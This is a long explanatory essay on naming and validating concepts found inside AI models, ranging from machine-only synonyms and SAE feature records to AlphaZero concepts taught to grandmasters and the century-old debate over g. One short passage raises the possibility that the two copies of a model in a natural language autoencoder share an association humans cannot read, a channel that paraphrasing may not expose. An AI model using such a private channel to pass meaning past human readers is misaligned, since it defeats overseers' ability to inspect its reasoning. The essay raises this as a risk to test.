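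All seven concepts also have English names, so the experiment provides little evidence about machine-only concepts. The closest example in the same study is another new word, trained on answers to which a Gemini model assigned a higher probability than to a reference answer. We can state that definition, but few people could tell which of two answers the model would rate as more probable. Requests with the new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. About 63% of the answers were also short, so Gemma may have learned to associate the word partly with brevity.

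In principle, the method could produce a word for an SAE feature. The responses to imitate would be ones that activate the feature, and the responses to avoid would be ones on the same topic that don't. The researcher could then ask the model to describe the word and check the description by plug-in evaluation, using the feature's activation strength as the score. But a word that works in a prompt is so far only part of the model's vocabulary, and people would still need examples to learn it.

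### A synonym for machines only

Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word they had trained it on for single-sentence answers. Its list included "absence", "no" and "lack". They thought "lack" had little to do with brevity, but tried it informally. Adding "Give me a lack answer" cut the average length of Gemma's responses from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, or 65% of the way to a single sentence. Its recipe for tiramisu became little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Using "lack" also cut the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been trained on the new word, from 37 sentences to 4.

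Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, an expression that people see as unrelated but that reliably causes the same behaviour in models. Spelling doesn't explain the effect, since "lack" shares no word fragments with any synonym they could think of, such as "laconic". In milder cases, asking for an "unrivaled" answer closed 25% of the gap to flattery, and asking for a "tiny" one closed 24% of the gap to wrong answers.

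Gemma and Gemini both come from Google and may share training data, so the result doesn't show that models in general would respond to "lack" in the same way. The comparison prompt made no extra request, so it's unclear how much any odd phrase would shorten a response. Asking for a "carpet answer" would be a useful baseline. People might also react in much the same way as the models, since someone asked for "a lack answer" might well guess that something should be missing and write less.

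Some of the other synonyms seem to be left over from the word that training started from. The embedding for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The one for short answers started from "accurate" and had the synonyms "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". A researcher who published those lists as definitions would mostly be describing the starting words. Retraining each embedding from a different starting word would show which synonyms persist, just as a second seed does for a feature.

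If even one case like "lack" is real, it matters for natural language autoencoders, because the verbalizer and the reconstructor are copies of the same model. They could share an association that no human reader has and use it without any hidden code. Paraphrasing might not expose this if the language model that writes the paraphrase has the same association. Translation into French probably would, so the small drop in FVE after translation is more reassuring than the one after paraphrasing.

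### Cattell's letters, numbers and invented names

Psychology has already tried both coined words and codes. Raymond Cattell, who published the Sixteen Personality Factor Questionnaire (16PF) in 1949, labelled its factors with letters from A to O, with gaps, followed by Q1 to Q4. For factors from laboratory-style tests of behaviour, he set up a "Universal Index" of numbers such as U.I. 24. The purpose was to let researchers agree that they had found the same pattern before they agreed on what it was. Everyday trait words came with meanings that a factor might not have, and a premature name could stop people from looking further.

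Biochemists had done something similar with vitamins, naming them by letter before anyone knew their chemical structures. When "vitamin B" turned out to be several substances, they named these B1, B2 and so on, and later dropped some of the numbers when the substances proved not to be vitamins. The remaining codes stayed usable through these changes because they didn't describe the substances.

Besides codes, Cattell gave many factors invented names, often made by combining parts of a longer phrase. "Premsia" came from "protected emotional sensitivity", and its opposite, "harria", from "hard realism". "Parmia", his name for boldness in company, came from "parasympathetic immunity", which refers to the part of the nervous system that calms the body.

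Most of these names failed. The current 16PF keeps the old factor letters but calls premsia "sensitivity" and parmia "social boldness". Hardly anyone outside Cattell's circle had learned the coined names, and people who use a questionnaire with clients need words the clients will understand. "Parmia" also committed everyone who used it to a theory about the nervous system. A coined word avoids everyday associations, but its inventor can still build a mistake into it.

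A few of Cattell's terms did last. Personality researchers still use "surgency" for a lively, outgoing disposition. Cattell's distinction between "fluid" intelligence, used to solve unfamiliar problems, and "crystallized" intelligence, built up from learning, is now standard in the study of mental abilities. "Fluid" and "crystallized" are metaphors made from ordinary words, which may be why people could remember them. They also marked a distinction that other researchers found useful.

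Cattell's codes kept the questions open, as he intended, but giving a factor a code didn't make it real. Other researchers often failed to recover the sixteen factors from similar data, and many settled on about five broad ones. Numbering a doubtful factor may even have made it look established, since people tend to assume that anything in a catalogue exists.

SAE features already have numbers, but these are less useful than Cattell's, because "feature 20,417" is only a position in one dictionary, and the same number in another dictionary would refer to an unrelated feature. A universal index would need one code for each direction that recurs across dictionaries, with a list of the matching features in each dictionary. Unstable features would get no code, and the index would have to allow for groups of features that together cover a plane or a curve.

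### What to record beside a name

To judge a name, whether it is a plain label, a long description or a coined word, a reader needs to know what it was attached to and how it was tested. The table shows a record for the imaginary weather-report feature, with invented figures.

| Entry | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Permanent code | W-0031 |
| Current name | None; "some weather reports, pattern unknown" |
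| Model and version | The exact release, including any later fine-tuning |
| Layer and direction | Layer 20; feature 20,417 of a dictionary of 65,536; a file with the direction and the encoder weights |
| Stability | Matches in 8 of 9 other training runs, at a cosine of 0.7 or more |
| Score and baseline | "Weather reports": 0.99 with random inactive texts, 0.50 with inactive weather reports. People find the intruder among weather reports in 13 of 20 sets, against 4 expected from guessing |
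| Known mismatches | Also active on some shipping forecasts; not tested outside English |
| Grounds for withdrawal | Fewer than half of ten new training runs contain a match, or people do no better than guessing on new examples |

The model version matters because further training can change what a direction means. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that an NLA still worked on lightly fine-tuned versions of its original model, and that reconstruction was noticeably worse only for the largest model they tried. This gives some hope that names may carry over too, but a feature's examples are easy to rerun on the new version, so there is little reason to assume its name still applies without checking.

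The choice of layer can determine whether the descriptions mention a concept that connects a model's habits. In the auditing experiment, an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the network produced descriptions that mentioned reward models. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned the model's individual habits but not reward models. Someone who looked only at the later layer could have concluded that the model had no concept connecting those habits.

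For a feature with a label, the record should give the label's score next to that of a suitable random baseline. For a description from an NLA, it should report how well people sorted new texts using the description, separately from its FVE. For a coined word, the record should include the examples used to train it, the starting word, and the results of plug-in evaluation for any description.

Known mismatches belong next to the name rather than in an appendix, because most people will see only the database entry. The label "References to coffee (also 'coffin')" is ugly, but it would have kept readers from assuming that the feature responds only to coffee.

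Researchers are more likely to leave out the grounds for withdrawal than any other entry. These grounds work best when researchers write them down before running the tests, since it is easy to explain away a bad result once a name is in use. A coined word should also be withdrawn if somebody finds a plain phrase that fits the feature equally well. The feature then keeps its permanent code, which nobody reuses for anything else, and the old name stays in the record with the reason for dropping it.

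## Teaching people a concept only the machine has

A new word for a machine-only concept is useful only if people can learn to recognise the concept. The best evidence that such concepts exist comes from image classifiers, a chess program, and models of proteins and genes. Researchers have also tried to teach the chess concepts to people.

### Patterns that predict well but look like noise

An adversarial example is a picture changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make an image classifier give the wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that many of these errors come from real visual patterns that people can't see. Researchers had previously tended to see the errors as flaws in the classifier.

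They use "feature" for any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two classes, written y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is also robust if the average stays positive when an adversary makes the worst permitted small change δ to every picture:

average of [ smallest value of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful feature that fails this condition is non-robust. To test whether such features predict anything in normal pictures, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. They altered each training picture slightly so that a classifier put it in a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". Then they trained a new network on these pictures.

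Almost every label looked wrong to a person, but the new network classified 63.3% of normal pictures correctly. Guessing would get 10%, and a network trained on the original data got 95.3%. In a harder version, every picture from one class received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible content would learn to give wrong answers. Accuracy on normal pictures was still 43.7%. The network must have learned something from the invisible changes that also distinguishes real cats from real dogs.

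Some adversarial examples don't involve such patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that use predictive features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. Other non-robust features may be less alien than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) describes small patterns that seem meaningless by themselves but are entangled with patterns people can see.

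The philosopher Cameron Buckner asks whether non-robust features are discoveries or artefacts. An artefact is a repeatable pattern produced by the interaction between an instrument and the world. A train's horn, for instance, seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the horn itself doesn't change. Listeners who know why can use the drop to calculate the train's speed, but others will draw a false conclusion about the horn. A non-robust feature could similarly predict "cat" reliably without being a property of cats. It could also be a real property that people can't perceive, like the plumage colours that birds with four types of colour receptor can distinguish and most people can't.

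Buckner suggests applying several very different methods to the same data, since an artefact of one method is less likely to appear in the others. Ilyas and colleagues found some evidence of this kind. They trained networks of five designs on the mislabelled pictures, and the designs that learned most from them were also the ones most easily fooled by adversarial examples made for another network. This suggests that different designs pick up the same features. But all the networks learned by classifying labelled pictures, so an artefact of that kind of training could appear in all of them.

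### Finding a concept in AlphaZero

Chess is a better place to try teaching people a machine's concepts, because a grandmaster can see everything on the board. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves for a position and evaluates it, and a search program uses both outputs to explore possible continuations.

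Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction v in activation space, but they don't use an SAE to find it. They compare the continuation that the search preferred with worse ones that it rejected, on the assumption that a concept explains the preference. If so, activations from the preferred line (z⁺) should score higher along v than activations from a rejected line (z⁻). For each concept they solve this problem:

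minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|

subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t

The inequality is reversed for plans that aim to avoid something, such as losing a piece. The problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is also the best overall. The minimised sum is a sparsity penalty, which favours directions that use few of the activation's numbers.

Suppose the activations contain three numbers, and the preferred line exceeds one rejected line by (2, 1, 0) and another by (2, 0, 1). We require v to score the preferred line at least 1 higher in both comparisons, because without a margin a vector of zeros would satisfy the condition. The solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0), which uses only the number that differs in both comparisons. Minimising the sum of squares would instead give about (0.44, 0.11, 0.11), which also uses the two numbers that each differ in only one comparison.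 In AlphaZero, the main layer searched has 16,384 numbers.

They first tested the method on concepts people already have. On new positions, the required inequalities held 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for strategic themes from a set of training puzzles, and 76% for concepts used by Stockfish, another chess program.

### Filtering for teachable and novel concepts

Schut and colleagues looked for advanced concepts only in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. Many of the directions they found still represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so they used two filters.

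The first filter was teachability. For each candidate concept, the researchers collected positions that exemplify it and chose as the student the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the teacher's top move less than 20% of the time. They trained the student to imitate the teacher's move probabilities on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. A control student, trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, improved much less on the concept's positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

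The other filter was novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. The activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions in the main layer, compared with 7,857 for the human games, although the positions themselves were about equally varied. They then tried to rebuild each concept from k directions found in each set of games:

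novelty = error with human-game directions − error with AlphaZero-game directions

A concept passed if this was positive for every k tested. The filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 18 in every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

An important weakness of the novelty score is that it doesn't directly measure what people understand. Both sets of activations come from AlphaZero's network, so the score depends on which positions people reach. A plan that every grandmaster knows but rarely has a chance to play could score as novel.

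### What the grandmasters learned

The pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all among the world's strongest players. Each studied three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first chose a move in each puzzle without help. Then they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They received no name or verbal definition for any concept.

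| Grandmaster | Before | After | Puzzles across all three phases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

These percentages correspond to 12 puzzles per phase for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, so the fourth improved by one puzzle. Together, the four solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. If all the puzzles were independent and equally hard, chance would produce a difference that large about 4% of the time. But the first grandmaster accounts for five of the eleven extra solutions. Without that player, the totals are 13 and 19 out of 40, a gain that could easily be luck.

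In the clearest success, one grandmaster's score on the puzzles for a concept rose from zero to two out of four. The concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one early puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated it to that square. In one continuation, the weakness made it worthwhile to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. After studying such examples, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's moves in two new positions. One of those moves forced a rook onto a passive square before White began play on the other side of the board.

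This is weak evidence by itself. A player with a steady one-in-four chance of solving each puzzle would score zero and then at least two about 8% of the time. The study had 13 player-concept pairs, so we would expect about one such result by chance.

Another concept involved valuing space and active pieces above material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's pawn advance in one of the first puzzles but missed the queen move that was part of the plan. In a later puzzle, the same player rejected AlphaZero's move because the opponent's rook could then protect an extra pawn. AlphaZero's calculations showed that the rook would be badly placed there. Schut and colleagues conclude that the player hadn't learned the concept and may have needed more examples.

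The study's main weakness is that it compared the grandmasters only with their own earlier scores. The student networks had a control group trained on random positions, but the grandmasters did not. Their scores may have improved because they learned AlphaZero's general style, or because the later puzzles were easier. A better experiment would have some players study random AlphaZero positions in the middle phase and swap the first and last puzzle sets for half of the players.

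The scoring also counted only AlphaZero's move as correct. This is reasonable when one move is clearly best, since AlphaZero plays better than any person. But in one endgame AlphaZero's move forced an immediate draw, and a grandmaster objected that other moves also drew while giving the opponent a chance to go wrong. Another puzzle had several good moves, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge this as a shortcoming of their selection method. The scores may understate learning, because players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

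It is unclear whether any of these concepts was machine-only. Players already knew that a bishop can provoke a weakening pawn move, but the way AlphaZero used this idea was unfamiliar. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero often applies known concepts with different priorities, and they count new connections between known concepts as superhuman knowledge. If "machine-only" means that no human concept comes close, their examples are borderline, but they are still better evidence than AlphaGo's 37th move because the same direction had to be useful in many positions.

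Before coining a word for one of these concepts, researchers could show trained grandmasters new positions and ask which ones are examples of it, as in the intruder test. If the grandmasters agreed, that would suggest they had learned the same concept. Choosing AlphaZero's move doesn't show this, because two players can choose the same move for different reasons.

### Unannotated features in proteins and genes

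Scientific models may contain unfamiliar concepts about the natural world, and researchers can check their features against something other than the machine's own choices. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on a small version of ESM-2, a model that learns to predict hidden amino acids in protein sequences. They compared each layer's 10,240 features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of reviewed protein annotations. Up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a concept, but more than 80% of features across layers had no Swiss-Prot label. When they shuffled the model's weights, no features matched those concepts, although hundreds still matched individual amino acids.

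A low match can also result from where a database label begins and ends. One feature was active on two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision was perfect, but its recall was only 0.011 when Simon and Zou counted amino acids. When they counted domains, its recall was 1, because it was active in every domain in the test set.

A concept without an annotation may already be known to science. One unannotated feature responded to a hexapeptide beta helix, a structure biologists had already named. Databases are also far from complete. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that a leading database of short protein motifs (recurring sequence patterns) had only about 350 entries in 2025, partly because identifying a motif by experiment takes so much work.

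The proportion of unmatched features also depends on what counts as a match. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells. Of its 82,525 active features, 52.4% had a statistically significant association with an entry in at least one of five databases. Each of the other 39,284 could be noise, an artefact, known biology missing from those databases, or a discovery.

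A second database can sometimes show whether a feature's unexpected activation is an error or reflects a missing annotation. Simon and Zou found a feature that marked a known motif, the Nudix box, in many proteins. It was also strongly active on a protein for which Swiss-Prot listed no such motif. InterPro, another database, did list a Nudix motif for that protein, so the feature had identified an annotation missing from Swiss-Prot.

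Laboratory experiments can test features that no database covers. Another of Simon and Zou's features was active next to the sites where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound. It was also active in related proteins with no recorded binding sites, which suggests where those sites might be. Simon and Zou note that these predictions still need validation. A biologist could replace the amino acids at a predicted site and measure whether the protein still binds the compound. This experiment could refute the prediction even if researchers had only a number for the feature and no name.

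Such a test checks only one consequence of a feature. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* found features that point to previously uncharacterised amino acids, which may help small antibody fragments withstand heat. Changing those amino acids and measuring the temperature at which the fragments unfold would test that idea, but the experiment wouldn't show what the features do in other proteins. Experts also still had to work out the features' physical meaning by hand.

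A surprising feature can also reveal a problem with the data. *Decode-gLM* (2025) reports features for viral DNA in a genomic model whose training data were supposed to exclude viral genomes. The researchers traced these features to contamination in the reference databases. Without that check, they might have concluded that the model had learned something about viruses from other organisms' DNA.

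### Tests where researchers know the answer

Researchers can test how well a search works by hiding known concepts from it and checking whether it finds them. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Stevens, Beattie and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on a vision model's activations for about 56,000 pictures of fish, without labels for body parts. They then checked its features against ten parts, such as the head, eye and dorsal fin, that experts had marked in other pictures. Nine of the ten had a feature that met their standard for a match. Rare parts were harder to find than common ones, which suggests the method would also tend to miss rare unknown structures.

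The standard was fairly lenient, requiring an average precision of 0.3, where 1 would mean that the feature ranked every patch showing the part above every patch that didn't. The study shows that a dictionary can contain useful features nobody asked for, but Stevens and colleagues used the body-part labels to choose the best of 16,384 features for each part. Someone looking for an unknown structure wouldn't have those labels and would have to recognise the right feature among thousands.

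Researchers have run similar tests on genomic models. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, found that SAE features matched known annotations better than the raw activations of the DNA model Evo 2 in 42 of 55 comparisons. In 26, the F1 score was above 0.7. The annotations cover concepts biologists already have, so these results don't show how many unmatched features are meaningful.

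### Will machines and people converge on the same concepts?

If capable systems all end up with much the same concepts, machine-only concepts should be rare or temporary. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued for the Platonic representation hypothesis, their term for the idea that models trained on different data and tasks are converging on a shared representation of reality. The related natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, is that the world is structured so that many different minds will find the same summaries of it useful. A tree, for example, is a convenient unit for almost anyone predicting what happens in a forest.

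Huh and colleagues compared which items language models and image models treat as close neighbours. Better language models agreed more with the image models, but the agreement reached only about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1. The researchers left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

Stevens and colleagues compared three sizes of the same vision model. Of 150 everyday classes, 24.5% had a matching SAE feature in the smallest model, 43% in the next and 45% in the largest. This fits the idea that larger models acquire more human-like concepts, but all three had learned from the same larger model. The SAEs also differed greatly in sparsity, with about 95 features active on each patch in the smallest model and 6.5 in the largest.

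Other comparisons with people give less support to convergence. In 2023, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues tested how well image models predict which of three objects people will pick as the odd one out. Training data and objectives mattered much more than model size, which made almost no difference. Thomas Fel and colleagues reported in 2022 that as image classifiers became more accurate, they relied less on the parts of a picture that people use. Training the classifiers to use those parts brought them closer to people, so greater accuracy doesn't have to lead to divergence.

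Different models can also learn the same features without those features matching human concepts. Ilyas and colleagues expect independently trained classifiers to learn similar non-robust features because those features are in the data. If they are right, finding a pattern in several models is evidence that it isn't just a quirk of one model, but it doesn't make the pattern a human concept.

The two sides often measure different things. Suppose a small model has 100 concepts, 60 of which people share, and a larger one has 300, 120 of which people share. Shared concepts have doubled, as believers in convergence would expect, but machine-only concepts have risen from 40 to 180, as Hewitt and colleagues would expect. Studies that start with a list of human concepts can detect only the first change.

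Researchers could repeat Schut and colleagues' search on versions of AlphaZero from weak to superhuman, with the same filters and a proper control group of players. If the gap between machine and human concepts widens with ability, stronger versions should yield more concepts that grandmasters don't already have. If concepts converge, that number should level off or fall as the program approaches the best possible play.

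## Keeping a name from being taken for a cause, with g as the example

A name can fit the evidence well and still mislead people who use it as an explanation. If "general intelligence" only means that people who do well on one test tend to do well on others, then "She passed every exam because of her high general intelligence" restates the result without giving a cause. Reification is the mistake of assuming that because a statistical summary has a name, it is a real thing that can cause other things. Psychologists have argued for more than a century over whether people make this mistake with g, the proposed general factor of intelligence.

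### From correlated scores to mental energy

Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, found that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and proposed that one general factor lay behind all the scores. A single factor implies more than positive correlations. Suppose it has loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 on four tests. Multiplying these in pairs gives the correlations between the tests:

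| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test 1 | – | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Test 2 | 0.56 | – | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Test 3 | 0.48 | 0.42 | – | 0.30 |
| Test 4 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | – |

The columns are proportional. Tests 1 and 2 correlate with test 3 at 0.48 and 0.42, and with test 4 at 0.40 and 0.35. Both pairs are in the ratio 8 to 7, so 0.48 × 0.35 − 0.40 × 0.42 = 0. Spearman called such an expression a tetrad difference and treated values near zero as evidence of a general factor. The check needs at least four tests because one factor can reproduce most sets of three positive correlations, whatever caused them.

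Spearman (1927), in *The Abilities of Man*, went further and suggested that g was a kind of mental energy. A review with the same title describes the idea as separate engines, one for each specific ability, running on a single source of energy. A report in Time's *Science* column called g "an innate fund of mental energy" and compared it to an all-round handyman in the brain. The tetrads are not evidence for any of this, because they would be just as close to zero if g reflected the quality of each child's schooling.

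In 1938 Thurstone used rotated factors to describe several "primary" abilities, such as verbal ability and word fluency, with no general factor above them. As the four-test example of rotation showed, such an account can fit the same correlations as an account with g. But when Thurstone let his factors correlate, a more general factor could explain the correlations between them, and by 1941 he had accepted a second-order g of this kind.

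### Thomson's dice

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to attack Spearman's inference. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), he built ten imaginary tests from 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted towards only one test each, while the other 36 counted towards several, but never more than five of the ten. One throw of all the dice gave one imaginary boy's scores on the ten tests.

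Two tests correlate if they share dice. Their expected correlation is the number of shared dice divided by the square root of the product of the number of dice in each test. For example, one pair of tests used 20 and 21 dice and shared five, so their expected correlation was 5/√(20 × 21) = 0.24. Across all pairs, the expected correlations differed by an average of only 0.016 from those of a set of tests that did have a general factor. Thomson calculated that telling the two sets apart would take more than a thousand subjects.

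Thomson and his students then threw the dice for a class of 36 imaginary boys and applied Spearman's own criterion, on which a value of 1 indicated a general factor. The average was 1.04, since the criterion's correction for sampling error can push it above 1. Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the overlaps in advance. Thomson agreed that the arrangement wasn't random but replied that a criterion that couldn't detect the arrangement couldn't prove that a general factor existed. He also warned readers not to conclude that general ability was a fiction, because the mathematics didn't settle the question.

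In later work Thomson dropped the hand-picked overlaps. Suppose the mind contains N small, independent elements, and each test draws on a random share of them. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, sets out the calculation. If two tests use shares p₁ and p₂, they have p₁p₂N elements in common on average, so their correlation is

r = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

With 1,000 elements and shares of 0.64 and 0.49, the two tests use 640 and 490 elements and have about 314 in common. The tests therefore correlate at √(0.64 × 0.49) = 0.56. A third test with a share of 0.36 correlates with them at 0.48 and 0.42, and a fourth with a share of 0.25 correlates with the first three at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. These are the correlations in the table above, although no single cause affects all four tests.

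Tredoux, who defends Spearman, replies that the elements are only "a gaggle of little gs", or general ability cut into pieces. The arithmetic partly supports this. The sum of a person's 1,000 elements correlates with the four tests at 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and on average it accounts for all the correlation between them, so it meets Spearman's conditions for being g.

But the total has no effect beyond those of the elements. If someone could change the mind directly, strengthening a single source of energy would raise all four scores, whereas strengthening one element would raise only the scores of tests that used it. Correlations between scores cannot distinguish these cases.

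Tredoux's better objection is that Thomson never explains why one test uses 64% of the elements and another 25%. These shares are the squared loadings, renamed. Thomson's model is therefore a poor account of how people solve problems, but still a good counterexample to the claim that Spearman's correlations require a general cause.

### Gould's charge and the replies

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould made reification a central charge in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), arguing that psychologists had turned a vague social idea into a "thing" with a place in the brain. He wrote that another rotation of the factors removes g without losing any information, so there is no special reason to treat g as an entity. He added that two opposite causal explanations fit g equally well. People might do well on most tests because they were born cleverer, or because they had enough to eat, good schools and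 books at home.

Carroll (1995), in *The Mismeasure of Man (commentary by J.B. Carroll)*, answers that using a noun for a factor doesn't turn it into a physical object. Physicists use the nouns "mass" and "gravity" in the same way. Carroll treats a factor as a source of differences between scores, and any claim about its cause as a hypothesis for later research. He also points out that heredity and environment can both contribute to these differences.

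Carroll also rejects the argument from rotation. Choosing axes with simple structure adds information about which tests measure which abilities, and if those axes are correlated, a general factor reappears at a higher level. Carroll estimates that this second-order g, which Gould had called weak, typically makes up about half of what a cognitive test shares with other tests. He concedes that a g from mostly verbal tests may lean towards verbal ability, and that psychologists still disagree about whether g is one trait or a mixture.

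This is a good defence of factor analysis as a method, but it doesn't support the claim that g is "mental energy", which is the kind of claim Gould was attacking. Gould's argument also has a gap, because g could still be a cause even if rotation shows that correlations can't establish it as one.

The psychologist Arthur Jensen and other defenders of g relied more on its consistency and usefulness. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises the evidence that general factors from independently designed test batteries correlate above 0.95, and that g predicts job performance, education and health. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical regularity, from psychological g, a single capacity that explains why the tests correlate. The consistency is strong evidence for psychometric g but much weaker evidence for psychological g, because Thomson's model predicts it too.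 In that model, any large and varied battery would draw on the same pool of elements.

Prediction doesn't require a single cause either. Thomson compared factors to a cost-of-living index, which may predict wage demands quite well even though people actually pay the separate prices of bread, rent and fuel.

### Abilities that help one another

In 2006 the psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another way to get a general factor, called mutualism, in which abilities help one another grow. For example, a child with a large vocabulary may learn more from a lesson in reasoning, and a child who reasons well can work out the meanings of new words. Each ability i has its own limit Kᵢ, and ends up at

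xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

where Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. Suppose that three abilities have uncorrelated limits with equal variance, and that each gains a fifth of the level of each of the others. Their final levels then correlate at 0.5. A single factor with a loading of 0.71 on each would produce the same correlations.

In process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, every test item requires several mental processes. Some are specific to words or shapes, but others, such as holding information in mind and ignoring distractions, are needed for many kinds of item. A weakness in one of these general processes can lead to a wrong answer even when the specific skills are strong. Scores on tests with very different content therefore correlate. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* (Schmank, Goring and colleagues, 2019) describes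 g, under this theory, as an index of many abilities rather than a psychological attribute.

Each account has trouble with some of the evidence. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* notes that after a century of research, supporters of g still don't agree on what it is or how it works in the brain. Critics of Thomson's theory point to narrow tests that load highly on g, although a narrow test should use few elements. Repeating a list of digits forwards and backwards should use many of the same elements, but scores on the two tasks are often only modestly correlated. Brain damage can also impair one specific ability, which is surprising if every task uses elements scattered at random.

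Researchers have tried to settle this by comparing how well different models fit the scores. Schmank and colleagues compared factor models with network models, which connect the tests directly and have no hidden variable. Each connection is a partial correlation, the correlation that remains between two tests when the others are held constant. *The Effects of Using Partial or Uncorrected Correlation Matrices* replied that networks fit better only on partial correlations and much worse on ordinary ones. A later reanalysis, *Investigating the Structure of Intelligence Using Latent Variable and Psychometric Network Modeling*, found that both kinds of model fit acceptably. It concluded that a direct comparison couldn't be justified, because the networks were exploratory and the factor models tested a structure chosen in advance.

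A better comparison might not have helped. In the mutualism example, the three correlations are the same as under a single factor, so every statistic calculated from them, including the partial correlations, is also the same. An experiment could distinguish the two accounts. If teaching raised the limit of one ability by 1, under mutualism that ability would rise by 1.11 and each of the others by 0.28. If the correlations came only from a common cause, improving what is unique to one ability would leave the others unchanged. The experiment would be slow, because mutualism describes growth over years of childhood.

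### What a name has to earn

In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out what became the standard account of when a name such as "anxiety" is justified, which they called construct validity. Researchers can't observe anxiety directly, so they test a questionnaire by checking predictions about its scores. If the questionnaire measures anxiety, scores should rise before an operation, fall with treatment, and agree more with other signs of anxiety than with signs of, say, tiredness. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the questionnaire, the theory of anxiety, or both.

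A factor's loadings are only a starting point for its name. If "verbal ability" is the right name, people with high scores should also do better on verbal tasks that weren't in the factor analysis. If they do just as well on unfamiliar number puzzles, the name is probably too narrow.

Psychologists also learned to watch for two mistakes about names. The jingle fallacy, which Edward Thorndike described in 1904, is to assume that two things are the same because they have the same name. The jangle fallacy, which Truman Kelley added in 1927, is to assume that two things are different because they have different names. Kelley's example was tests of "intelligence" and tests of "achievement", which measured much the same thing.

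Feature labels can lead to both mistakes. Five features with labels about coffee can respond to different texts, and one feature can be labelled "cooking" in one database and "verbs that tell the reader to do something" in another. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) mention testing for the first mistake by checking whether a feature's description also fits unrelated features.

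The psychometrician Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2004 that successful predictions aren't enough to show that a test measures an attribute. The attribute must exist, and differences in it must cause differences in the scores. g may not meet this demanding standard, but the standard makes clear what someone claims by saying that a test "measures intelligence". Someone who uses g only as an index can avoid making that claim.

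A year earlier, Borsboom and colleagues had pointed out that a factor found by comparing people need not exist inside any one of them. For instance, one factor might explain why some pupils get better marks than others, but it can't show how any one pupil's mind works if that pupil's good and bad days depend on several unrelated things.

### General factors in AI benchmarks

AI developers test language models on batteries of benchmarks, and these scores correlate too. *Benchmark correlations*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks.

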